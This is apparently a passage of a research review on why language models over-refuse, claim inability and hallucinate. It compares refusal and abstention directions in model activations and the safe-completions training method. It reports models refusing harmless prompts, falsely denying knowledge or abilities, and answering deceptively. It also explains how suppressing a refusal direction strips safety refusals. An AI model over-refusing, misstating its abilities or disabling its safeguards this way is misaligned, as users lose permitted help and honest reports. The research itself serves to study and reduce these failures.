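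Further experiments suggest that much of the problem comes from using a fixed opening, whatever it says. Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each reason-only response. Llama then answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, almost as few as with the refusal statement. When they used 15 different refusal statements instead of one, it answered 55%. A likely explanation is that a model easily associates risky words with an opening that all the safety examples share.

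To see which words the models reacted to, the researchers removed words from the prompts one at a time and measured how much the prediction for the start of the response changed. They then inspected the results for 79 harmless prompts by hand. After training on statements and reasons, Llama's prediction depended mainly on words relevant to the meaning in 7 prompts and on a risky-looking word in 48. After training on reasons alone, it depended on relevant words in 78.

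The most direct test of this explanation gives weaker support. Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to responses to prompts containing one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot", and tested Llama on 50 harmless questions for each word. For all five words, the model answered fewer questions containing the chosen word than after training on reasons alone. But the drop for "kill" was only three questions. The drop for "money" was twelve, but nine of those questions also went unanswered when the statement was attached to a different word.

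Changing the form of the responses had little effect on accuracy. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama's three main versions averaged between 53.3% and 54.1%, and Mistral's between 46.2% and 47.7%. A model can therefore over-refuse much less without scoring much higher on these tests. The comparison doesn't show how refusal training as a whole affects accuracy, because all of these versions had safety training.

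### "Cannot" and "should not" in the training data

Training data also contains refusals unrelated to harm. Von Recum and colleagues sorted 8,650 refusals into "cannot" and "should not", and more than half of them came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The "cannot" group covers missing information, missing skills, unsupported formats and faulty premises.

The collection doesn't show how common each kind of refusal is in training data. The researchers found many of the refusals by searching for text similar to refusals they already had, which favours familiar wording. They judged that an unbiased count would require many people to label a large random sample, which wasn't feasible. Some public datasets also filter refusals out altogether.

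The reasons for refusals can be hard to tell apart. Four people independently sorted 501 refusals, chosen for variety, into categories, and all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Many responses gave no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. The wording of such responses also gives a model trained on them little help in distinguishing a harmful request from a question it can't answer.

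Safety refusals often add to the confusion by saying that the model can't help. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a style rule for OpenAI's models under which a refusal should usually contain a brief apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply". Most readers will understand "I can't help with that" as "I won't", but claims of ignorance are harder to read that way. Researchers on *unlearning*, who try to remove particular knowledge from a model, sometimes train it to make such claims. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists stock replies for this purpose, including "That hasn't been included in my training data", which is false if the model did learn the information in training.

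Such examples might teach models to misstate what they know or can do, but the evidence is thin. For *Won't vs. Can't*, Anthropic asked Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, whether it was "physically" able to draw various things using text characters. It said it could draw a cat or a mango, but that it couldn't draw a bomb or tear gas. The model switched its answer this way in about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, and never in the opposite direction. However, Anthropic chose which examples to publish and makes no claim about how often this happens or why.

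Röttger and colleagues noticed something similar in Llama 2. The model called a question about blowing up a balloon "not meaningful" when it had its original safety instructions, but explained how to do it when they were removed. The model therefore had the knowledge, but in this case the instructions, rather than a difference in training, caused the false claim.

False claims of inability may also be uncommon in newer models' responses to harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* examined how 16 recent models responded to 200 harmful prompts. Most models usually justified their refusals by calling the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, rather than by claiming to lack an ability.

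Models do sometimes deny abilities they have, but none of these studies tested whether the wording of refusals in training causes it. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same harmful prompts, using "I won't" as the refusal for one and "I don't know how" for the other, then compare how often each copy wrongly claims ignorance about harmless subjects.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

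Some developers have moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe responses that include an explanation or offer alternatives. OpenAI introduced its version, *safe-completions*, with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method bases the reward on whether the answer is safe rather than on whether the model correctly refused the request.

Yuan and colleagues show why this matters with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. One is worded like an engineering problem, and the other sounds more suspicious. The refusal-trained o3 fully answered the first and flatly refused the second. One of those responses was a mistake, and which one depends on whether the details are dangerous.

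In safe-completion training, supervised fine-tuning teaches three kinds of response. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline with a short reason and a safer alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each response for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$
r=h\cdot s.
$$

Complete instructions for a harmful act might have $h=1$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with $s=1$ but $h=0.1$ would earn 0.1, while a safe general explanation with $h=0.6$ would earn 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal, so the model can still earn a good reward when it has to decline.

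Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training by using each on one of two otherwise matched models similar to o4-mini. They also compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning model, though those two differ in many other ways. Human reviewers rated the safety of responses to 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour, and picked the more helpful response in each pair or called it a tie.

| | Safe responses | Chosen as more helpful |
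|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 15% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's. The matched model trained with safe-completions did slightly worse than its counterpart in one category, openly malicious requests about illegal acts.

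In automatic grading, helpfulness on malicious prompts also rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. The human comparisons are better evidence because the reviewers used their own judgement.

The clearest effect on reliability is higher coverage, because the model now gives some kind of answer to requests it used to refuse. Whether selective risk rises or falls depends on how often those extra answers are wrong. The reward has no separate term for accuracy, so a harmless but false answer loses reward only if the model that scores helpfulness detects the error.

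Safe-completions also make reliability harder to measure. A response that explains how a virus spreads but omits laboratory details is neither a full answer nor a refusal, so testers need a rule for counting it. General statements may also be easier to get right than exact quantities, so a model could make fewer errors just by giving less detail.

GPT-5 did make fewer factual errors than o3, but OpenAI trained for that separately. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), developers gave the model tasks with broken tools or missing information and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When the researchers removed the images from a set of questions about images, GPT-5's reasoning model responded deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. On AbstentionBench, a test that includes unanswerable questions, it abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have,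 up from 44%.

The gain was smaller on SimpleQA, where GPT-5's reasoning model got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. None of these figures isolates the effect of safe-completions. Testing the matched models for factual accuracy could isolate it, since they differ only in their safety training, but Yuan and colleagues compared them on safety and helpfulness instead.

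## Whether refusing harm and admitting ignorance use the same parts of the model

In the models researchers have examined, the mechanisms behind safety refusal and abstention partly overlap. Estimates of the overlap range from almost none to a large majority, depending on the model, the prompts and the method. The evidence best fits the view that models detect harm and ignorance separately but partly share the mechanism that makes them decline in either case. Refusal training that strengthens the shared part could make a model decline more often without making it better at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

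### How to measure a direction

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or word fragment. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and find the direction from the points for one kind of prompt to the points for another.

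Researchers usually test this with the *difference-in-means* method. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The safety direction would be their difference, (3, 1). If the averages were (4, 6) for questions about things that don't exist and (3, 3) for answerable questions, the ignorance direction would be (1, 3).

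*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions $a$ and $b$ align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is

$$
\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{3\times1+1\times3}{\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{10}}=0.6.
$$

If the ignorance direction were (−1, 3), the cosine would be 0. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.6 means 36% and 0.2 means 4%. With thousands of numbers per layer, unrelated directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared the measured directions with random ones and found cosines typically within about 0.02 of zero.

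A cosine measures only the angle between two directions. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers strengthen or suppress it while the model runs and count how many prompts the model then declines.

### One direction for safety refusals

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then tested the candidates on a small separate set of instructions and kept the one that most affected refusals while changing the model's other behaviour little.

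The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but they refused far fewer when the researchers suppressed this *refusal direction*. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless instructions too. For example, a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

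The yoga reply shows that the direction can produce a safety refusal where there is nothing dangerous to detect. But the direction is the difference between average activations on harmful prompts, which the models refused, and harmless ones, which they answered, so it combines at least recognising harm and preparing to decline. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues separated the two. They found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction a few tokens later, just before the reply. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful.

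*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several independent directions that each control safety refusals. It also reports that two directions can be at right angles and still affect each other when researchers intervene on one of them, so a cosine of zero does not show that two directions are independent.

### Abstention that survives without the safety direction

Arditi and colleagues did not examine what happens when a model lacks an answer, but Aaliyan did in *Two Refusals or One?* (2026). Aaliyan used contrasting pairs of prompts to extract a safety direction and an ignorance direction from Llama-3.1-8B, then compared them at every layer. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 and peaked at 0.183. The two directions were also most pronounced at different layers.

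Aaliyan then suppressed each direction to see whether the other behaviour weakened. At the setting with the strongest effect, suppressing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16% of harmful prompts. The model's rate of abstention (saying it didn't know) went from 82% to 88%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Smaller checks on two other models gave similar results. At the layers where their safety directions were most pronounced, the cosine between the two directions was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B. Storing the Llama model's parameters at lower precision, as people often do to save memory, barely changed either direction.

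Suppressing the ignorance direction had only a weak effect on behaviour, even though a simple classifier could tell from the activations which prompts called for abstention, with no mistakes on new examples. This weakens the case for separation. If abstention in this model is hard to disrupt even through the direction computed for it, its survival when the safety direction is suppressed is less surprising. That survival still rules out the simplest alternative, that one dominant direction controls both refusal and abstention.

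### Eleven kinds of refusal and a common response

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared many more reasons for declining in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. For each of 11 categories, they computed directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Six categories concern safety, policy or professional advice, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, which call for abstention in the sense used here. Two more cover requests for things a text model can't do, such as transcribing audio, and questions that treat the model as a person. The last category is over-refusal.

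In Gemma, the cosines between the directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Hate speech and help with crimes had almost the same direction (0.92). When the researchers drew new samples of prompts from a single category, the cosines were about 0.96 or higher, so the differences between categories are not just sampling noise. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and policy and one for unclear or impossible requests.

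Despite these differences, strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each model initially refused half of each kind. At the strongest reported setting, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Some directions raised refusals less in the other two models, but the rates for harmful and harmless prompts stayed close there too.

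The effects were less uniform at lower strengths. At 60% of the strongest setting, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones (94% versus 47%), while the direction for help with crimes made it refuse every prompt of both kinds.

The directions changed the reason given in the reply more than anything else. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its nature or abilities, even though the prompts were harmful. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals treated the prompt as unclear, and with the direction for help with crimes, 88% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen. This is another reason to distrust the wording of a refusal, since the model can give different explanations for declining the same request.

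Suppressing a safety direction in Gemma cut its refusals of hate speech and crime prompts from 100% to zero, but 34–45% of refusals remained in the four categories of unclear or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues summarise the refusal rate for these four categories after the intervention as roughly 30–50% across all three models, although in Llama and Qwen it ranged from about 10% to 50%. They chose the prompts based on what Gemma refused, so Llama and Qwen have no matching figures from before the intervention.

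They take the remaining refusals as evidence that these refusals involve something beyond the safety direction. But more than half of Gemma's refusals of unclear and impossible requests disappeared, whereas Aaliyan found no loss of abstention in Llama. A second test used prompts that each model had refused and a safety direction from another sample. Suppressing that direction undid 96% of Gemma's safety-related refusals but only 25% of its others. In Qwen, the figures were 92% and 76%. The overlap seems to differ a good deal between models.

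The effect also depends on the sample of prompts. In Gemma, this second direction undid 76% of all refusals, while another direction computed from the same dataset of safety prompts undid only 2%. A direction computed from 32 prompts may have a stable angle but still be a poor way to control the model's behaviour.

Joad and colleagues looked for common parts using *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. In each of the 11 categories, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active for refused prompts than for answered ones. Nearly 900 of the top 1,000 features were the same in all 11. Some of this overlap may arise because ten of the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

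### Why the estimates differ so much

Son and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for overlap. Their matched prompts differ mainly in whether the target is fictional or real and private. They paired each prompt with an answerable or harmless counterpart, giving 213 sets of four. At the layer where the safety and ignorance directions aligned best, the cosine similarity between them was 0.70 to 0.79 in all six Llama, Qwen and Gemma model versions they studied.

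Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations. Classifiers trained to separate privacy-invading or harmful requests from harmless ones recognised unanswerable questions with 80–86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on unanswerable questions reached only 58–63% on harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. The activation differences between harmful and harmless requests therefore seem to contain more of what refusing harm and admitting ignorance have in common. In the account the researchers call *commit-then-specify*, a shared component commits the model to declining, and later layers specify whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule.

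Itai and colleagues also used matched prompts but found a much lower cosine similarity. They replaced real people, books and films with fictional ones, and harmful tasks with harmless ones, while keeping the rest of each prompt the same.

| Study | Model | Cosine between safety and abstention directions |
|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
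| Joad and colleagues, safety prompts from WildGuardMix | Gemma-2-9B | 0.13 and 0.31 |
| Joad and colleagues, safety prompts from CoCoNot | Gemma-2-9B | 0.55 and 0.72 |
| Son and colleagues | Six versions of three models | 0.70–0.79 |

The two middle rows use the same model and method to compare safety with incomplete requests and with questions that have no definite answer, and differ only in the source of the safety prompts. The abstention prompts came from CoCoNot and the harmless ones from WildGuardMix. A direction based on CoCoNot's safety prompts can therefore reflect CoCoNot's style as well as its content, and so can the abstention directions. This shared style would raise the cosine between the directions even if the model had no shared way of declining.

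The matched prompts of Son and colleagues avoid that problem but may introduce a smaller one. In their example, the unanswerable question asks for a fictional character's phone number, and the answerable version asks for the Library of Congress's. The privacy question asks for a neighbour's number, and the harmless version asks for the building management's. Both pairs contrast an individual with an institution, which could make the two directions look more alike. This shared contrast is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the cosine similarity in a newer Qwen model was still 0.76 on a second set of 125 examples based on XSTest's prompts.

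The low and high cosines probably also differ because of how the models responded to the prompts. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models declined the two prompts they should decline and answered the other two. Both of their directions therefore include the difference between being about to decline and being about to answer. Itai and colleagues chose prompts by content alone, and Qwen3-4B sometimes answered questions about fictional things. Their ignorance direction may therefore reflect detecting fictional things more and declining to answer less. If so, both cosines could be accurate but measure different mixtures of detection and declining.

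Low cosines don't rule out effects on behaviour, a caution also found in the work on the geometry of refusal. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in a real film. The unmodified model said it did not recall the character and expressed uncertainty. After they weakened its safety direction, it named Emily Lacey, an actress who doesn't exist either. More generally, changing the safety direction changed how often the model abstained, even though the cosine was only 0.19. So in this model, part of what supports safety refusals also limits hallucination.

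Topic could be a further confound, because harmful requests and unanswerable questions tend to be about different things. Joad and colleagues labelled the subjects of their prompts and found that each of the 11 categories covered many subjects, always including politics and law. They also rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities while keeping the subject the same. A direction computed from the rewritten prompts raised the number of Gemma's refusals that cited its abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings they tried did not shift the reasons given for refusing towards the intended type, so the directions seem to track the kind of refusal only partly.

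### What a shared way of declining would do

These results are consistent with each other if a model detects harm and ignorance separately but declines through a partly shared mechanism. Separate detection would explain why the directions differ and why Llama kept abstaining in Aaliyan's experiment. A shared mechanism for declining would explain why strengthening any of the 11 directions increases refusals of everything. This is an inference from several studies, none of which traced the whole path from detection to declining in one model.

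A toy example shows what this would mean for reliability. Suppose a model declines when the sum of a harm signal, an ignorance signal and a general readiness to decline is greater than 1. Two trivia questions each have a harm signal of 0. The ignorance signal is 0.3 for the question the model would get right and 0.8 for the one it would get wrong. If its readiness to decline is 0, the model answers both.

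Training that only strengthens the response to harm doesn't affect either question. Training that raises readiness to 0.3 makes the model decline the question it would have got wrong, and training that raises it to 0.8 makes the model decline both. The ignorance signal still ranks the questions in the same order, so raising readiness works like moving a confidence threshold. Coverage falls and selective risk may fall too, but at matched coverage the model is no more reliable than before.

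Experiments by Son and colleagues give some idea of what happens in practice. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on safety data alone, then tested them on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The selective risks below are calculated from their published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model and test | Declined, before → after | Selective risk, before → after |
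|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 17% → 32% | 24% → 28% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 31% → 58% | 61% → 64% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 25% → 40% | 40% → 34% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 35% → 55% | 80% → 67% |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 12% → 42% | 22% → 22% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 40% → 53% | 56% → 60% |

Safety training made all three models decline more factual questions, by 13 to 30 percentage points. The remaining answers became more accurate only in Qwen. In Llama on TriviaQA, right answers fell by almost 15 points and wrong answers by less than one, so nearly all the additional refusals replaced right answers, in net terms.

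The safety data was meant to reduce over-refusal as well as improve safety. After training on it, Llama refused 12% of the XSTest prompts that look harmful but are harmless, down from 26%. So the same training made Llama better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones and more likely to decline to answer trivia questions.

Training in abstention alone made two of the three models refuse more of XSTest's harmless prompts. Refusals rose from 26% to 60% in Llama and from 35% to 55% in Qwen, but fell from 83% to 69% in Gemma. All three models refused more of the plainly harmful prompts from another test.

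A shared way of declining would produce spillovers like these, but other causes could contribute. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can reduce a model's general ability. After safety training, Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71% to 57%, and Llama's fell from 63% to 57%, so some of their wrong answers may reflect lost ability. Son and colleagues did not measure whether training had strengthened the shared direction, which would be the most direct test of whether a shared way of declining explains the spillovers.

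### What models can refuse before refusal training

Refusal training may also strengthen a tendency that models already have. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three *base models*, which have had pretraining but no post-training. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused about 3% of harmless requests.

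Kissane and colleagues took refusal directions from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) and tested them in the base models. Adding the directions produced more refusals, and suppressing them removed nearly all refusals. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reinforced something already present in these two base models.

Recent base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their pretraining text. Readers of the post also pointed out that developers filter this text and sometimes add synthetic data or examples of instructions. Kissane and colleagues accept this as a limitation. They had included LLaMA 1 partly because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but suppressing its refusal direction did not stop it from refusing, and fine-tuning seemed to change its refusals more deeply.

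Adding the direction from LLaMA 1's base version often led it to say that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. The researchers call these "incompetent refusals". LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its replies are limited evidence, but they suggest that a model can learn to decline by claiming inability before being trained on a safety policy. Later training could then use the same tendency for both safety refusals and abstentions.

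Other work attributes more of the refusal mechanism to post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse transfer and found that a base model's refusal direction has only a limited effect in the post-trained version. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.155 between an early form of the refusal mechanism in a base model and the finished one. This was twice the level expected if the two were unrelated, but small enough that the paper treats the mechanism as newly created by post-training. These findings are compatible with those of Kissane and colleagues if a base model has a rough tendency to decline and post-training builds a more effective mechanism on top of it.

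The training method also matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse by three methods. Training on chains of reasoning that justify each safety decision produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models. Two copies of a model trained by different methods could therefore refuse the same requests but differ in how much their safety refusals and abstentions overlap. All the direct comparisons of the two behaviours used open models with 1.8 to 12 billion parameters. The overlap could be quite different in much larger models with longer and more varied post-training.

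## How a model that detects a gap in its knowledge may still answer

A language model can answer a question even when its activations mark the question as unanswerable. For the model to abstain, its activations must differ when it lacks an answer, that difference must influence whether it answers or declines, and its reply must tell the user that it lacks an answer. Most of the research below finds a usable signal in the activations but finds that this signal only weakly influences whether the model answers.

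These failures look alike from the outside. The expression cot(−540°) is undefined because computing it requires dividing by zero. If a model replies "0", its activations may contain no sign that the question is impossible, or a sign too weak to change the reply. The third step can also fail. A model that reasons in writing before replying may note that a price is missing, assume one, and give the user a total without mentioning the assumption.

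### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have traced these steps most closely for questions about names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active for one group of names and not the other.

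Some features separated known from unknown names across all four kinds of name. One was active for known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that did this best were in the middle layers, so the signal is there before the model writes any of its answer.

The features also affected what the model did. In the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to describe. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma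 model and in Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of the effect comes from how the model recalls facts. Language models contain *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position in the text to another, and some of them copy facts from the position of a name. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, these heads copied less information from the name's position, even for known names.

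The third step was less reliable. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the features shifted these replies only slightly.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, in which declining appears to be the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and unfamiliar names activate them further. Features for known names and known answers suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds that it can't find a record of Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When researchers strengthened the known-answer features, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport.

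This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, which would have suppressed the "can't answer" features. When researchers suppressed those known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The failure occurred at the first step, because the model's signal tracked whether the name was familiar, not whether the model knew the fact.

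The evidence from Claude covers only a few prompts, and changing the model's behaviour took much stronger activations than normally occur. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Michael Jordan question. The features therefore explain only part of what determines whether the model answers.

Both cases suggest that chat training can build real abstention. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the features controlled abstention in the chat model. They infer that chat training reused a way of recognising names that the model had learned in pretraining. The change is directly visible in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which says that Michael Batkin plays pickleball when it simply continues a text about him, but abstains when it replies as an assistant.

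Google reported that, to reduce hallucinations, it included training examples that encouraged Gemma 2 to decline. Anthropic likewise trained Claude not to guess when acting as an assistant. These examples are the best case for post-training as a source of reliability, but they aren't evidence that safety refusals teach models to abstain, because the training targeted missing knowledge directly.

### Impossible sums and broken code

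Questions that break a formal rule show more clearly that one of the first two steps can happen without the other. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) wrote 800 pairs of maths prompts and 800 pairs of Python prompts, with one answerable and one impossible prompt in each pair. The impossible maths prompts include dividing by zero and taking the square root of a negative number when only real numbers are allowed. The impossible Python prompts raise an error or never finish running. The answerable and impossible prompts were similar in length, so a model couldn't use length to tell them apart.

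Du and Hu tested 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They took each model's activations just before it began its reply and removed the main sources of variation among answerable prompts, such as topic and phrasing. They then found an impossibility direction by applying the difference-in-means method to half of the prompts, and tested it on the other half.

The measure was *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The mean AUC across the 11 models and two subjects was 0.939, meaning the impossible prompt scored higher in about 94 of every 100 such pairs. The lowest AUC was 0.841, for the smallest model on code. Without the removal step, the AUC was still 0.907.

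The models' replies were much worse. Du and Hu's counts imply that the four models they examined most closely pointed out the problem in just under half of the impossible prompts and gave ordinary answers to the rest.

The signal doesn't seem to involve the mechanism for safety refusals. The mean cosine between the impossibility direction and the safety refusal direction was 0.087, and no value was above 0.13. Without the removal step, the mean was 0.24, but about four fifths of that came from the patterns that the step removes.

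A low cosine might only reflect the different topics of harmful requests and impossible sums, so Du and Hu computed another direction from impossible prompts alone. They compared prompts where the model pointed out the problem with those it answered without comment. This direction had a mean cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. This suggests that detecting the problem and pointing it out are partly linked, and that neither is closely aligned with refusing harm. Directions at right angles can still affect each other, so a more direct test would be to suppress the safety direction and check whether the model still points out impossible prompts, as Aaliyan did for abstention.

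Du and Hu next strengthened or weakened the impossibility direction while four of the models wrote their replies. Strengthening it should make a model wrongly say that an answerable prompt has no valid answer. Weakening it should make a model answer an impossible prompt whose problem it had previously pointed out. The table shows how many percentage points more often each effect occurred than with a random direction, using the best of four strengths.

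| Model | Maths, strengthened | Maths, weakened | Code, strengthened | Code, weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Ten of the 16 effects are between 33 and 52 points, and the other six are smaller but positive. Picking the best strength for each test makes the effects look somewhat larger. In most of the weaker cases, high strengths also made the model write garbled text, which Du and Hu did not count as a success.

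These tests show that the direction affects behaviour, but not that strengthening it is a good way to prevent made-up answers. In a broader test on 16 models, strengthening the direction on impossible prompts reduced made-up answers by an average of 13 percentage points in maths and 9 in code. But this test identified made-up answers by searching for phrases, and the reductions include any effect that random directions would also have had.

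The labels for the four-model experiment are also imperfect. A language model helped assign them under written rules, and the first author checked only the uncertain cases. A second check of 37 apparent successes for Mistral on code rejected 10, although the best result for that test stayed at 35 points. The labels for Qwen3-8B had no second check.

Results were weaker for missing facts, which matter more for everyday hallucinations. Du and Hu tested these with questions about a passage that did not contain the answer. Strengthening the direction changed behaviour by only 4 to 24 points in the four models, and in the broader test it reduced made-up answers by less than one point. They couldn't properly measure the effect of weakening it, because the models almost never said that the passage lacked the answer. For questions with a false premise, they tested only whether the impossibility direction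 could detect the problem. Its AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 in an earlier set of eight models.

An impossible question is also different from one that the model would get wrong. The impossibility direction separated hard answerable questions from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61, compared with 0.96 for impossible questions. Ferrando and colleagues looked more directly for signs of error in a small Gemma chat model. Among the questions that the model answered, one feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. That feature would be more useful for lowering selective risk on ordinary questions, but it is a much weaker signal than the impossibility direction is for impossible sums.

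Pointing out that a problem is impossible also may not count as abstention. "Undefined" is the correct answer to cot(−540°), and a model can give it without lacking any knowledge. In the four models Du and Hu examined most closely, none of the roughly 50 impossible prompts per model and subject produced an explicit "I cannot answer". A correct reply to these prompts doesn't need the language of refusal, which may explain some of the distance from safety refusals.

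### A signal that arrives late

Du and Hu describe the problem as a routing failure, in which the signal exists but doesn't reliably reach the part of the model that declines. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in more detail how this could happen. They studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

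Just before a model replies, it gives every possible next word or word fragment a score. The researchers compared the highest score for a word that would begin an answer with the highest score for one that would begin an abstention:

$$
\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}.
$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched the model's behavior 97.6% of the time. On average, $\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

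Each layer's components add to or subtract from $\Delta$. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstention in later ones. Even when a model abstained, it leaned increasingly towards answering through the first 80% of its layers, then reversed sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions when this late shift towards abstention is too small.

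Making the correction stronger mostly traded one kind of error for another, much like moving a confidence threshold. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that favour abstention by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions that they leaned towards declining rose from 32% to 42%.

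The researchers got better results by training a small neural network to predict from the same components' activity whether a question was answerable. Compared with following the sign of $\Delta$, this reduced over-abstention from 32% to 13% and raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered also fell, from about 30% to 25%. The models' activations therefore contained information about answerability that the models didn't fully use when deciding whether to answer. As with Du and Hu's impossible prompts, however, the results don't cover answerable questions that a model would get wrong.

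### Reasoning models that notice a missing premise

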